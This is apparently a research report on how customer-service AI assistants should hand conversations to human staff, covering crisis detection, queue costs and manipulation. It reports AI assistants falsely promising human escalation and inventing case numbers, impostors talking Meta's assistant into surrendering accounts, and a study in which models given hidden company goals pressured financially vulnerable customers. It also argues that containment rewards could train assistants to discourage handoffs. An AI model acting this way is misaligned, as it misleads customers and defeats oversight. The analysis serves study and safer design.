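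AI help can also change how people feel about the work. Zhang and Narayandas (2025), in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, asked agents at an American meal delivery company to rate their mood at the end of each day. Agents who worked only by chat, where AI suggested replies, became happier. Those who also answered phone calls or emails became less happy on days they worked without the AI. The company randomised when each agent got the tool, but the estimated gain for chat-only agents seems too big to take literally, at 2.1 points on a scale from −3 to 3.

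Zhang and Narayandas also found that the AI made agents less likely to be in a very good mood. In interviews, agents said that solving a customer's problem was rewarding. Clicking a suggested reply may be easier, but it gives them less to be proud of.

### Summaries that save time and pass on mistakes

A summary of the conversation should save the human agent from reading all of it. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, reports that AI summaries reduce the work agents do after a call, but gives no figures. The Korean survey suggests the opposite. One worker quoted in the headline of Lee's article has spent an extra hour on such work after each shift since the centre introduced AI. Whether a summary saves time probably depends on how often the agent has to correct it.

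Suppose an agent takes two minutes to read the shop's chat history and 30 seconds to read a summary. If the agent's time costs 75 cents a minute, the summary saves about $1.13. But if one summary in 50 leads to a mistake that costs $60, the average loss per summary is $1.20, which is more than the summary saves. A mistake costs much less if the agent notices it, so the summary's format matters as well as its accuracy.

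Summaries are riskiest when the assistant has misunderstood the problem, which is also when a handoff is most likely to be necessary. If the assistant mistakes a second payment for a hold, it may write "customer impatient about pending hold". The human agent then starts with the wrong diagnosis and a poor opinion of the customer. A second model could write the summary instead, but it might repeat the mistake by relying on what the assistant told the customer.

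The shop can avoid some of these mistakes by having code copy facts from its records, such as the order number, the status of each payment and every action the assistant took. The model then needs to summarise only what the customer wants and what she has said. Each statement could link to the message it comes from, so the agent can check the important ones in a few seconds. The agent can also confirm the main point with the customer before refunding anything.

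Companies could measure the benefit of handoff summaries by randomly giving agents either a summary with the full history or the history alone. They could then compare handling times to see how much time the summaries save, and compare repeat contacts and corrected refunds to find some of the mistakes.

### What a handoff rule can do for staff

The rule can help human agents if it gets the assistant to hand over before the customer becomes angry. In Altman's figures, an angry customer takes 4.6 minutes longer than a neutral one. The agents in those figures served 2.3 customers at once, so the extra time takes up about two minutes of an agent's work, or $1.50 at the shop's rate. When the assistant decides whether to try again, it should count that $1.50, multiplied by the chance that a failure will anger the customer, as a cost of trying.

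The rule can also limit how many hard cases an agent gets in a row. The chance that an agent's next three chats would all be hard was about 3% before the shop had an assistant, and it is 42% now. To limit agents to two hard chats in a row, the shop could follow every second hard chat with a simple one. But this would require 15 simple chats for every 30 hard ones, and only 10 are left.

To make up the difference, the assistant would have to hand over five chats that it could have solved. That would take 20 minutes of the agents' time and make five customers wait. Five four-minute pauses would take the same time without making those customers queue. Unlike pauses, however, simple chats keep agents familiar with routine problems and give them an easy success.

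Pauses have little effect on which customers reach a human. A two-minute pause after every handoff would raise the cost of agents' time per handoff from $6 to $7.50 and lower the threshold for the double charge only from 0.85 to 0.825. The bigger problem is protecting the pauses when the queue is long. A BT worker told Dencik and colleagues that advisers once had two paid breaks and now have none. ICMI, a trade organisation for service centres, recommends planning for more unscheduled time because people can't sustain as much activity when every case is hard as they can when the work is varied. With enough work for five people, a team of six would be busy 83% of the time and a team of seven 71%.

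It is harder to say how long the pauses should be, or whether two hard cases in a row is the right limit. A contact center could vary both at random between shifts and compare sick days, repeat contacts and how tired agents say they are.

Altman suggests sending each new customer to the agent with the lightest load, measured by customers' anger as well as the number of chats. This is better than always choosing the agent who copes best with angry customers, because that agent would soon have the longest run of them. Software that detects anger makes mistakes, so agents should also be able to ask for a pause.

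After each chat, the human agent could mark the handoff as needless, too late or badly summarised, with one click and an optional comment. The shop would learn which requests need a different handoff threshold, and it would collect some of the human judgements that learning to defer requires. Agents will report honestly only if the reports can't be used against them. O'Brady describes union agreements that restrict the use of performance data for discipline, and workplaces in Germany and Italy where managers may monitor teams but not individuals.

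Workers also need to see that somebody acts on what they report. In the Korean survey, only 1.5% of respondents said management had consulted workers before introducing AI.

Agents see only the customers who reach them, so they can report needless handoffs but not missed ones. A shop that relied on these reports alone would gradually make humans harder to reach. It could correct this by paying the same agents to review a sample of the chats that the assistant did not hand off, which would also give them some time away from the queue.

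## Which conversations should go to a human whatever the assistant's confidence?

A company can make the handoff mandatory in some cases, however confident the assistant is. For example, a customer who asks about a refund may also write that she doesn't want to live any more, or the person asking may be a thief using her account. Weighing a human agent's time against a possible mistake works well enough for a double charge, where the time costs six dollars and the mistake costs sixty, but not in these cases.

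### Where the threshold breaks down

The ordinary threshold depends on what a mistake costs, and nobody knows that figure when a life is at risk. If the shop set it at 1 million dollars, the assistant could carry on only if it made fewer than 6 mistakes per million such cases. At 10 million dollars, the limit would be 0.6 per million. The shop couldn't check either standard, because showing with 95% confidence that the assistant met the looser one would take about 500,000 cases in a row without a mistake, or more than 800 years at 50 cases a month.

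Raising the penalty for a mistake doesn't turn the threshold into a prohibition, as Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, shows with a small example. An action gains *G* if all goes well, but has a probability *ε* of causing a forbidden outcome with a penalty of *M*. A system that maximises its expected gain will act whenever

(1 − *ε*) × *G* − *ε* × *M* > 0, which is the same as *ε* < *G*/(*G* + *M*).

With a gain of 6 dollars and a penalty of 1 million dollars, the assistant acts whenever the risk is below about 6 in a million. A higher penalty lowers that limit but never brings it to zero. A company might reasonably accept so small a risk, as people do whenever they drive. In practice, though, the assistant has to estimate the risk itself, with almost no examples of rare disasters to base the estimate on.

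An assistant's confidence can also be justified but concern the wrong question. Suppose a customer asks how to close her account and adds that she won't be around to use it, which could mean she is thinking of suicide. The assistant may be 99% sure of the steps for closing an account, so under a rule that hands over only low-confidence conversations, it would carry on.

Finally, using the threshold means treating mistakes as losses that average out over many cases. A human agent can correct a wrong delivery date if the customer writes again, but nobody can restore an erased account without a backup, and money sent to a thief rarely comes back.

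### Six kinds of conversation

The table lists the main candidates for a mandatory handoff, with an example of each at the shoe shop.

| Situation | Example | Why confidence isn't enough | Who should take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to life | The customer mentions chest pain while arguing about a parcel | Minutes matter, and the assistant can't see her | Emergency services |
| Signs of self-harm or abuse | She writes that she can't go on, or that her partner checks her orders | The request itself may be easy to answer | Trained staff or a crisis line |
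| Suspected fraud or account takeover | A new email address, a new card and a refund request arrive within an hour | A thief may answer every question correctly | The fraud team |
| Vulnerable circumstances | The missing 60 dollars was her food money | An ordinary delay does unusual harm | Someone who can make exceptions |
| Contested legal rights | She says the law entitles her to a refund that the shop's policy denies | The assistant knows the policy, but the policy is what she disputes | Someone who can overrule the policy |
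| Action beyond the assistant's authority | She asks for a credit above the assistant's limit | Being right doesn't give it permission | Someone with that authority |

The case for a mandatory rule is strongest for danger to life and limits on authority, and weakest for vulnerable circumstances. A broad definition of vulnerability could cover a large share of customers, and a human agent who has to follow the same script can't help them much. Contested rights need a narrow definition too, or every customer who writes "this is illegal" would go to the front of the queue. Real disputes over rights do arise, however. The US consumer finance regulator, CFPB (2023), found that all ten of the country's largest commercial banks used chatbots in customer service, and the law often sets out how a bank must handle a customer's complaint about an error.

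The six also differ in how easily software can spot them. Code can compare a credit with a limit or notice that a card and an address changed on the same day. Besanson recommends building such rules into the tools themselves, because a model can ignore an instruction in its prompt but can't issue a refund that the tool blocks. The rules can also apply only to certain actions, so an assistant might answer questions freely but need approval for a credit decision in the same conversation. Recognising despair or abuse is harder, because it depends on understanding what the customer means.

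### How well do chatbots recognise a crisis?

Most published tests concern suicide and self-harm, and most study general-purpose chatbots rather than customer service assistants. They show whether a model detects a crisis and directs the user to help, but in nearly all of them no human is available to take over the conversation.

For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and listed what a good reply should do in each. A panel of three language models then graded replies from 25 models, at least one of which was also on the panel. The best model met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%.

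Recognising the crisis was often easier than responding to it. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step that would have connected the user with help. But when the researchers examined 200 of these conversations, 94.5% still contained some route to a human, though often a vague one. By those figures, about 2% of the recognised crises ended without any route. Longer replies also tended to score higher, so brevity may explain part of the shortfall.

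Safety filters can also fail by leaving a person in distress without a reply. One of the services that Rein and colleagues tested returned no reply in 34.2% of the conversations with escalating distress, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that rewards refusals would have counted each missing reply as a success.

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each suggestion of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject.

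Every chatbot suggested outside help, and did so in the first reply in 99.7% of conversations. That is a clear improvement on the earlier test in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, where only three of seven chatbots gave a specific number to call. But the chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped after fewer refusals.

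A chatbot can keep urging someone to seek help and still not give good care. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its advice almost every time but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe once the subject had changed. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal but rarely mentioned outside help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged users to seek help, only 2% asked what was stopping them. Nepal and colleagues don't know how long a chatbot should persist, and nobody has tested which approach leads more people to accept help.

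Moderate suicide risk seems especially hard for chatbots to assess. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of tests on older models, found that the models agreed adequately with clinicians when the risk was very low or very high, but not when it was in between. A mandatory handoff has to catch these unclear cases in particular, since an explicit threat is easy to recognise.

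### Why most alarms are false

A detector can catch most crises and still raise mostly false alarms. Shukla, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, report results from Supportiv, a service where people discuss their troubles in small groups with a human moderator. In 2024, its software flagged 12,602 chats that moderators also judged to involve a risk of suicide and 14,735 that they did not. It missed 1,799 chats that moderators judged to involve a risk. More than half of the alarms were false, even though about 8.5% of the chats involved a real risk.

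Such conversations are much rarer elsewhere. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose the same share of the shop's 100,000 monthly conversations does, which makes 50. If *r* is that share, *u* the fraction of real cases that a detector catches, and *v* the fraction of harmless conversations that it correctly lets pass, the share of alarms that are real is

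*u* × *r* / (*u* × *r* + (1 − *v*) × (1 − *r*)).

The table applies this to Supportiv's detector, the detector from *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), and the classifier for Sona, a mental health chatbot. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) tested Sona's classifier on conversations that clinical experts had labelled.

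| Detector | Real cases caught (*u*) | Harmless cases let pass (*v*) | Of the shop's 50 real cases, it catches | False alarms per month | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportiv | 87.5% | 90.5% | 44 | 9,500 | 0.5% |
| 2025 safety filter | 96.7% | 97.8% | 48 | 2,200 | 2% |
| Sona | 100% | 99.35% | 50 | 650 | 7% |

In the 2025 filter's own test, 87.5% of its suicide alarms were real, because such cases made up a much larger share of the test than they would of a shop's conversations. Sona's figures come from only 58 dialogues with active suicidal thoughts and 309 without, so it could plausibly raise between 200 and 2,300 false alarms at the shop.

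The shop's real rate may also differ. If only 5 conversations a month involved suicidal thoughts, the share of alarms that were real would be about ten times smaller. Customers also exaggerate. *Copewell* (2026) describes a wellness chatbot that caught every high-risk case in a set of 30 test scenarios but scored only 68% on frustrated exaggeration, which it tended to mistake for a crisis. The number of alarms also depends on the model. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three leading models flagged between 10.7% and 16.2% of the same 3,000 items as crises.

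A detector can be useful even if it raises many false alarms. If a person needs two minutes to read a flagged chat, at 75 cents a minute, reviewing all the alarms from the 2025 filter would cost the shop about 3,400 dollars a month. But only one in every 47 flagged chats would be a real case, so the reviewer may start to skim. A company can also go too far in avoiding false alarms. *CLARITY* (2025) describes a clinic's assistant with an emergency detector tuned to raise few false alarms. The detector's precision of 0.72 and F1 of 0.59 imply that it missed about half of the emergencies.

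Because so many flags are false alarms, the shop shouldn't automatically transfer every flagged customer. A trained employee could first read the chat while the assistant keeps talking to the customer, and join only if there is reason to worry.

### From the alarm to a person

Some providers already have a person review an automated alert before it is sent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name a friend or relative to be alerted. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the alert, and OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. That is too slow for someone in immediate danger, and OpenAI says the feature doesn't replace emergency services.

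Regulators have asked for less than a handoff to a human. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, according to Nepal and colleagues. By their count, nearly every chatbot now does this in its first reply, so a rule of this kind gives little guidance on what should happen next.

Sona goes further by having trained counsellors contact the user. In July 2026, Glasner and colleagues enrolled 650 adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. Over the following month, 172 of them set off 284 alerts. Most alerts came from a questionnaire, and 50 came from something the user said to the chatbot. Where the researchers could measure the delay, staff first tried to contact the user after 11.5 minutes on average.

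Staff reached only 73 of the 172 people, or 42%. Adding text messages helped, since staff had reached 31% in April using phone calls and then email, though the two groups of participants also differed. Of the 71 risk assessments staff completed, 30 found no risk, 40 found a risk that was not immediate, and one found a person with current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. Staff had tried and failed to reach that person a month earlier by phone, email and text. The second time, the person ignored the call but answered a text.

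Even this procedure didn't bring in a human during the conversation, because the classifier read each conversation only after it had ended. A user in danger first had to rely on the chatbot. No staff were on duty at weekends, when 8 of the 50 conversational alerts arrived.

### When nobody can take over

A mandatory handoff also needs a rule for when no human is available. Besanson provides one for actions that require approval. The system checks each proposed action before carrying it out, holds it if it needs a human decision, and sends it to someone with the authority to decide. That person can approve, refuse or change it, and the system checks any changed version again. Each held action has a time limit, based on how long the company can wait before reversing it becomes more costly. If nobody decides in time, the system rejects the action.

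In Besanson's example, a purchase order of 50,000 euros or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager's approval, and the system refuses it if none comes. Letting the order through instead would make the approval meaningless at busy times, when staff have the least chance to review it.

The rule also requires a company to compare its time limits with the spread of waiting times in its queue, not just the average. When the shop makes 70 handoffs an hour, the average wait is 9.3 minutes, just under a ten-minute limit. But by the same queueing model, about a third of customers would wait longer than ten minutes, and the system would refuse their requests without anyone looking at them.

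Refusing is a sensible default when acting could cause harm. If a customer asks at 2 a.m. to erase her account, the assistant can decline until the morning, and she loses only a few hours. But in an emergency, a refusal leaves the person in danger without help. Rein and colleagues score an empty reply zero for this reason. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a review of 27 studies, cites work by Collins and colleagues in which safeguards harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments.

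The assistant should therefore refuse the risky action but continue the conversation. It can give the emergency number, ask whether the customer is safe, and keep trying to reach a trained person. A crisis line is a necessary backup, but it has queues too. In 2020 the American suicide prevention lifeline answered only about 30% of chats and 56% of text messages, according to *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, though these rates may have changed since.

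Fraud needs a different default, because both acting and waiting can cost the customer money. A shop can hold a suspicious refund or delivery for a few hours until the fraud team starts work. If the alarm was false, the customer has lost some time. A bank has a harder choice, since freezing an account by mistake may leave someone unable to buy food.

### False assurances of a transfer

An assistant that wrongly tells a customer that help is coming may do more harm than one that admits it can't transfer her, because she stops looking for help elsewhere. In 2026, the American television station KIRO 7 reported that Daniel Fisk Bennett, who makes videos, had spent days asking Facebook's AI assistant to fix the name on his page. It told him, "I'm actually escalating it," gave him a case number and promised a reply from a human agent. When he challenged it, it said it had invented the number and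 hadn't created a ticket.

That admission is no better evidence than the promise, because the same system produced both. Meta did not answer the station's questions. But either the promise or the admission must have been false, and he had no way to tell which.

Two claims against OpenAI involve higher stakes. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide in 2025, allege that ChatGPT showed him a message about a handoff to a human but connected him to nobody. Daily Citizen's *The 5 Most Important Things New OpenAI Lawsuits Reveal About ChatGPT-4o* repeats a claim by lawyers for another user, Allan Brooks, that ChatGPT said it had reported its own behaviour to OpenAI's staff, though it had no way to do so. Both are one side's allegations about a model that is now old.

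Companies can prevent this failure without a better model. Program code should display the message that a handoff has begun, and only after the queue or ticket system confirms it. The code can also block, or at least check for, any such promise the assistant writes itself. Someone then has to make sure the case reaches a person. Sona's system kept reminding staff until they recorded an outcome, and all 365 alerts in the two parts of the study had one. *Chatbot Escalation Failure*, a record published by the computer seller Exxact, describes a customer who asked for an agent and received links to sales questions. The company closed the ticket before any human had replied.

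### Can a mandatory handoff do harm?

A human isn't always the safer choice. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models sometimes judged replies to suicidal people better than trained clinicians did, though the models were worse at responding to delusions. An untrained agent at a shoe shop with two other chats open may well handle a crisis worse than a good model would. This is a strong argument against sending these customers to the general queue, but a weaker one against sending them to trained staff, who can phone someone back, contact a relative or request a visit, as Sona's staff did.

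Some people talk to a machine because it isn't a person. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving professional care, and their most common reason for turning to AI was that they didn't want to burden anyone. The more serious their condition, the less they wanted the AI to escalate a crisis. One person in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) was frustrated that a chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and they never called one.

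A forced transfer could therefore drive away the people at greatest risk, or lead them to hide what they feel. But leaving them with the assistant can be dangerous too. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot and kept them from her therapist, parents and best friend before she died. Nobody can know whether she would have written as openly if she had expected a human to read it.

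People may also welcome contact that they wouldn't have requested. Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven users who had set off an alert, and several were glad that a real person had contacted them. Most were surprised, even though the app had told them it might happen. All seven had agreed to an interview, so we can't assume that the majority, whom staff never reached, felt the same. Still, their answers suggest that a company should explain clearly at the start that a person may contact the customer. In a crisis, it could add a human to the conversation without removing the assistant, and let the customer choose text over a call. If the customer refuses human contact, the assistant can ask why, which chatbots now almost never do.

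Some loss of privacy is unavoidable because the software has to scan everyone's messages to find the few that matter. With the 2025 filter, the shop's staff would read about 2,200 harmless conversations a month to find 48 people who might need help. The shop can limit the harm by showing reviewers only the relevant part of the chat, withholding the customer's name unless they decide to act, and keeping the alarm out of her sales record. OpenAI similarly leaves all chat details out of its alerts to trusted contacts.

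A careless response to a customer who is being abused can be dangerous as well as intrusive. If her partner reads her email or answers the phone, a message asking whether she is safe at home may reach him first. Trained staff should ask her in the chat how they can safely contact her, and should not send messages anywhere else until she answers, unless her life is in immediate danger.

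## Who can manipulate a handoff rule, and what resists it?

If every customer who mentions an emergency or a legal right reaches a human, some will mention one just to skip the queue. The company that writes the rule can misuse it too. Training may also give an assistant habits that keep customers from reaching human agents, even if nobody intended it.

### Customers who press for a human

Many customers press for a human because humans can grant more. McGill University's *Customer service chatbots are everywhere, but people prefer human agents* (2025) gives the example of a human agent who accepts a return a day or two after a 30-day deadline. Suppose a shop's assistant refuses a late return worth $60, and the customer values her time at 50 cents a minute. At a busy hour she would wait 9.3 minutes for a human and talk for 8, which is $8.65 of her time. Asking for a human is worthwhile if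 the agent makes an exception more than 14% of the time.

This isn't dishonest, and she may have a good reason for being late, but whether she gets the exception may depend on how she behaves instead. In *When and Why a Squeakier Wheel Gets More Grease*, Glikson, Rees and colleagues ran four studies of how service employees compensate angry customers. Employees who were less accepting of hierarchy offered more to the angriest customers, apparently because they felt threatened, while those who were more accepting of it offered them less because they considered the outburst inappropriate. Although anger works only on some employees, a handoff rule that reacts to frustration, as one of Alibaba's alarms did, could still teach customers that showing anger brings a human sooner.

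Bain argues that customers won't accept a refusal from a bot. But in experiments described by CUHK Business School, people judged the service less harshly when a chatbot refused their request than when a human did, because they expected little flexibility from a chatbot. Both claims can be true, since a customer may forgive the chatbot for following the rules and still look for somebody who can bend them.

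A flood of needless requests can do more damage than one persistent customer. At 60 handoffs an hour, the shop's ten agents have a combined 120 minutes to spare each hour. Fifteen extra requests of ordinary length an hour would use all of that time, as would 120 one-minute requests, and the queue would then grow without limit. If the threshold follows the queue, the flood also lowers the threshold, so the assistant keeps risky conversations with honest customers that it would otherwise hand off.

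The shop can limit this second effect by reserving some agents for mandatory handoffs and setting a minimum threshold for payment disputes, though other customers will then wait longer. It can also require a valid order number to join the queue, but that would shut out a customer who paid and never received one.

### Customers who prefer a machine

Some people avoid human agents because they find it easier to lie to a machine. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, asked participants to toss a coin ten times at home and paid them about 2 dollars for every winning toss they reported. Nobody could check the results, but about half the tosses should lose, so the researchers could estimate what share of losing tosses people reported as wins. It was 7.6% for people who reported to a person by voice call and 23.4% for those who used an online form.

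People lied only slightly less to an automated phone system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices than they did on the form. By the same calculation, they misreported about 20% of losing tosses to the phone system, compared with 12% in a typed chat with a person. A human voice alone therefore doesn't seem to make people much more honest.

In a second experiment, participants chose between the call and the form. About half chose each, but people who had earlier reported more wins were more likely to choose the form, by about 4 percentage points for each extra win. Maréchal and colleagues suggest that companies could aim their audits at customers who avoid live agents. This would catch some cheats, but it would also put many honest people under suspicion because they were at work or dislike phone calls.

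Those experiments began in 2013 and used simple machines. *No one is watching*, by Espartel, Rohden and Araújo, found a similar but weaker pattern with AI agents. In its pilot study, 94 people guessed how much a traveller would claim for a lost suitcase worth £500. The average guess was £807 if an AI agent handled the claim and £726 if a human did. In two further studies, people said they would be more willing to keep a £200 discount given by mistake if they had dealt with an AI agent.

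All these answers were about imagined situations. In the last study, 196 people chose between keeping the discount and reporting the mistake, and their choices didn't differ clearly between AI and human agents. People did feel less judged by AI, even after writing about a time when they had worried about what someone thought of them. A shop probably can't close the gap just by reminding customers to be honest.

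### Impostors deceive both kinds of support

In March 2026 Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could reset passwords and resolve account problems "from start to finish", according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that by the end of May, impostors had gotten it to give them control of other people's Instagram accounts, including the Obama White House's. Meta said it had fixed the problem, but more users reported losing their accounts the next day.

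Human staff have allegedly made the same kind of mistake. The household products company Clorox claims that in August 2023 its contractor Cognizant let a criminal into Clorox's network without checking who was calling. The Record reports that Clorox says it has a recording. According to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), Clorox's written procedures required staff to verify the caller, then notify both the employee and their manager.

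Cognizant replied in an emailed statement that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, which it "reasonably performed" (Carrier Management, 2025). In March 2026, a California judge dismissed one claim but let most of the $380 million lawsuit continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*).

Cognizant's staff were helping Clorox's employees, but agents who reset customers' passwords face the same risk. A July 2025 advisory from the FBI and partner agencies describes a criminal group that targets large companies and their contracted help desks.

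Neither case shows whether humans or assistants are easier to deceive, because nobody has reported how many attempts failed. If the accounts are right, a persuasive conversation was enough to gain access in both. But once somebody finds a weakness in an assistant, many people can exploit it on the same day, as happened after instructions for deceiving Meta's assistant spread online. However, a company can correct an assistant everywhere at once, whereas it has to retrain human agents.

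The assistant's handoff note can add another weakness. If it reads "customer verified" when the customer only knew an order number, the human agent may trust her with much more than that check justifies.

### How a containment target rewards giving up

A company has more control over the handoff rule than any customer, and a containment target gives it a reason to make humans hard to reach. The table shows three ways 100 conversations could end.

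| | Solved by the assistant | Abandoned unsolved | Reached a human agent | Containment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good assistant | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% |
| Weak assistant | 50 | 30 | 20 | 80% |
| Weak assistant that offers a human sooner | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% |

The good assistant and the weak one get the same score. Offering a human sooner helps 30 more customers but lowers the score by 30 points. *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*, an article from the chatbot company Unless, makes the same point about deflection rates, which also rise when a customer gives up and leaves.

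Nobody at the company has to intend harm. Its staff may try small changes, such as moving the contact button or adding a question before the transfer, and keep the ones that raise containment. Some of those changes will raise it by making customers give up. This may have happened when the vaccination clinic in Ningbo stopped telling callers how to reach a human.

Companies can also discourage customers on purpose. Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, model a service in which the first agent has little authority to pay compensation. A customer who wants more has to escalate the claim and put up with extra hassle. Their article *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019) describes a call centre whose agents could only replace an item or report on an order. Customers who insisted on a refund had to phone the company's American headquarters during business hours.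 An assistant that can track parcels but not issue refunds, and hands over only in office hours, would create the same obstacle.

Companies can reply that some friction is useful. According to the University of Minnesota, the research found that more hassle discourages minor and illegitimate claims, and may help companies control costs. A customer will continue if

*h* × *V* > *H*,

where *V* is the value of her claim, *h* is the chance that a human will grant it, and *H* is what the hassle costs her. Suppose the hassle costs 20 dollars. A customer with a 20% chance of getting an undeserved 60 dollars will give up, because she can expect only 12. But a customer who is owed 15 dollars and has a 90% chance of getting it will give up too, because she can expect only $13.50. The company saves money in both cases.

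Hassle also burdens some people more than others. Dukes and Zhu's article cites studies suggesting that the burden in customer service may be greater for women, African Americans and Latinos. A filter based on patience could therefore turn away people with equally good claims at different rates.

The companies' argument is stronger when the filter collects useful information. A question about the order number takes a few seconds and may make the handoff unnecessary, but asking the same question three times only measures how long the customer will persist. Gartner found that customers push back when AI acts as a barrier to reaching a human.

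The writer Cory Doctorow (2026) goes further in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, accusing most large firms of using customer service to wage "wars of attrition" against their customers, especially those who can't easily switch to a competitor. His column is opinion and doesn't measure how common this is. The California Chamber of Commerce, which he quotes, says the law should preserve access to humans when needed but otherwise let businesses choose their tools. California has nevertheless passed a law on reaching a human, and New York City has proposed rules against the "doom loop" of unhelpful automated replies, according to Davy (2026) in *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law*.

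### What an assistant could learn from its targets

Training on a containment target could teach an assistant to discourage handoffs without any instruction to do so. Suppose an assistant gets 1 point whenever a conversation ends without a human, and a customer has a disputed payment that it can't settle. If it offers a human and the customer accepts, it gets nothing. If it suggests one more thing to try, 20% of customers solve the problem and 40% give up, so it averages 0.6 points. Training makes higher-scoring replies more common, so the assistant would make that suggestion more often.

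Other training targets could also distort handoffs. An assistant trained on customer ratings might learn to grant doubtful refunds, or to hand over angry customers so that a human agent receives the bad rating. Training on sales might favour replies that keep customers away from human agents who would recommend something cheaper.

The evidence so far comes from related behaviour. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Williams and colleagues in which models trained to earn good feedback from people learned to target the users most open to manipulation. Jiang, Li and colleagues themselves tested what assistants do when a company gives them a hidden goal.

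The researchers first recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended when given no goal, then told the model to promote the other one. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money has to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. With no goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, it used her lack of money as a reason to take it. The table shows how often nine openly available models promoted the company's option across all the scenarios.

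| What the company's instructions included | Replies promoting the company's option |
|---|---|
| No goal | 13.9% |
| A goal | 54.1% |
| A goal described as approved company policy | 62.5% |
| A goal with 100 points for success | 69.3% |
| A goal the assistant must hide | 26.2% |

The instruction about points also told the models to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared, so the increase doesn't show that the points alone had an effect.

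To find out whether the models took advantage of vulnerable customers, Jiang and colleagues compared messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." They measured

(*e*₁ − *e*₀) − (*f*₁ − *f*₀),

where *e* is the share of replies that use the vulnerability as pressure, *f* is the share that use the opposite statement in the same way, and 1 and 0 mean with and without a goal. For the nine models with an openly stated goal, the result was 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 for distress. When the models had to hide the goal, the effect for money worries was still 10.2 points, while the one for distress almost disappeared.

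This behaviour is avoidable. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies, whichever instructions it was given. GPT-5.4-mini followed the goal more often, but it advised one customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it had been told to sell.

None of this shows that an assistant has learned to avoid handoffs in real customer service. Jiang and colleagues put the goal in the models' instructions instead of training them on it. They tested single replies to invented customers, and the goal was never to keep a customer from reaching a human. The closest example is a reply that discouraged a customer from getting a second opinion before spinal surgery.

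A company could test the risk by training two copies of an assistant, one rewarded for ending conversations without a transfer to a human and the other for confirmed solutions, then counting how often each offers a human to the same simulated customers.

### Identity checks, powers and limits

The handoff note should state how the assistant checked the customer's identity and when, so that the human agent doesn't accept knowledge of an order number as proof of identity for a password reset. A risky change should require a new check through contact details already on file, and the software should block the change until the customer passes it. Clorox's allegations show why a written procedure isn't enough. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who deceived Meta's assistant said their method failed on accounts with an extra login check, though this is only their own claim.

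Honest customers also fail such checks, especially if they have lost a phone or changed their email address. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests to change account details come from impostors. A check that stops 9 of the 10 but also blocks 2% of honest customers will block about 200 honest customers, or about 22 for every impostor it stops. The check is still justified if a stolen account does more than 22 times as much harm as a delay. The shop should also offer a slower way to prove identity, perhaps with documents and a day's notice to the old contact address.

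Giving assistants and human agents the same powers would remove one reason to prefer one over the other. But if a company does this by taking discretion away from its human agents, a customer with an unusual but good reason will suffer. If it gives the assistant every power its human agents have, it may repeat Meta's mistake.

It would be better for the assistant and human agents to apply the same standards. The shop could list acceptable reasons for a late return, such as illness or a delivery delay, and let either the assistant or an agent approve small refunds on those grounds. Agents could still make other exceptions if they recorded why. The shop could then add good reasons from those records to the list, and compare how often the assistant and the agents grant similar requests. Customers would gain less by shouting, though some would have to reveal personal circumstances to get an exception.

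Some limits should be set in program code outside the model, where persuasion can't change them. For example, the code could cap the assistant's refunds at 100 dollars per customer per month and require a second person to approve a payout soon after a change of contact details. The cap limits the loss from any one conversation in which someone deceives the assistant, but it also makes a customer seeking a refund for a faulty 140-dollar coat wait for a human, perhaps until morning.

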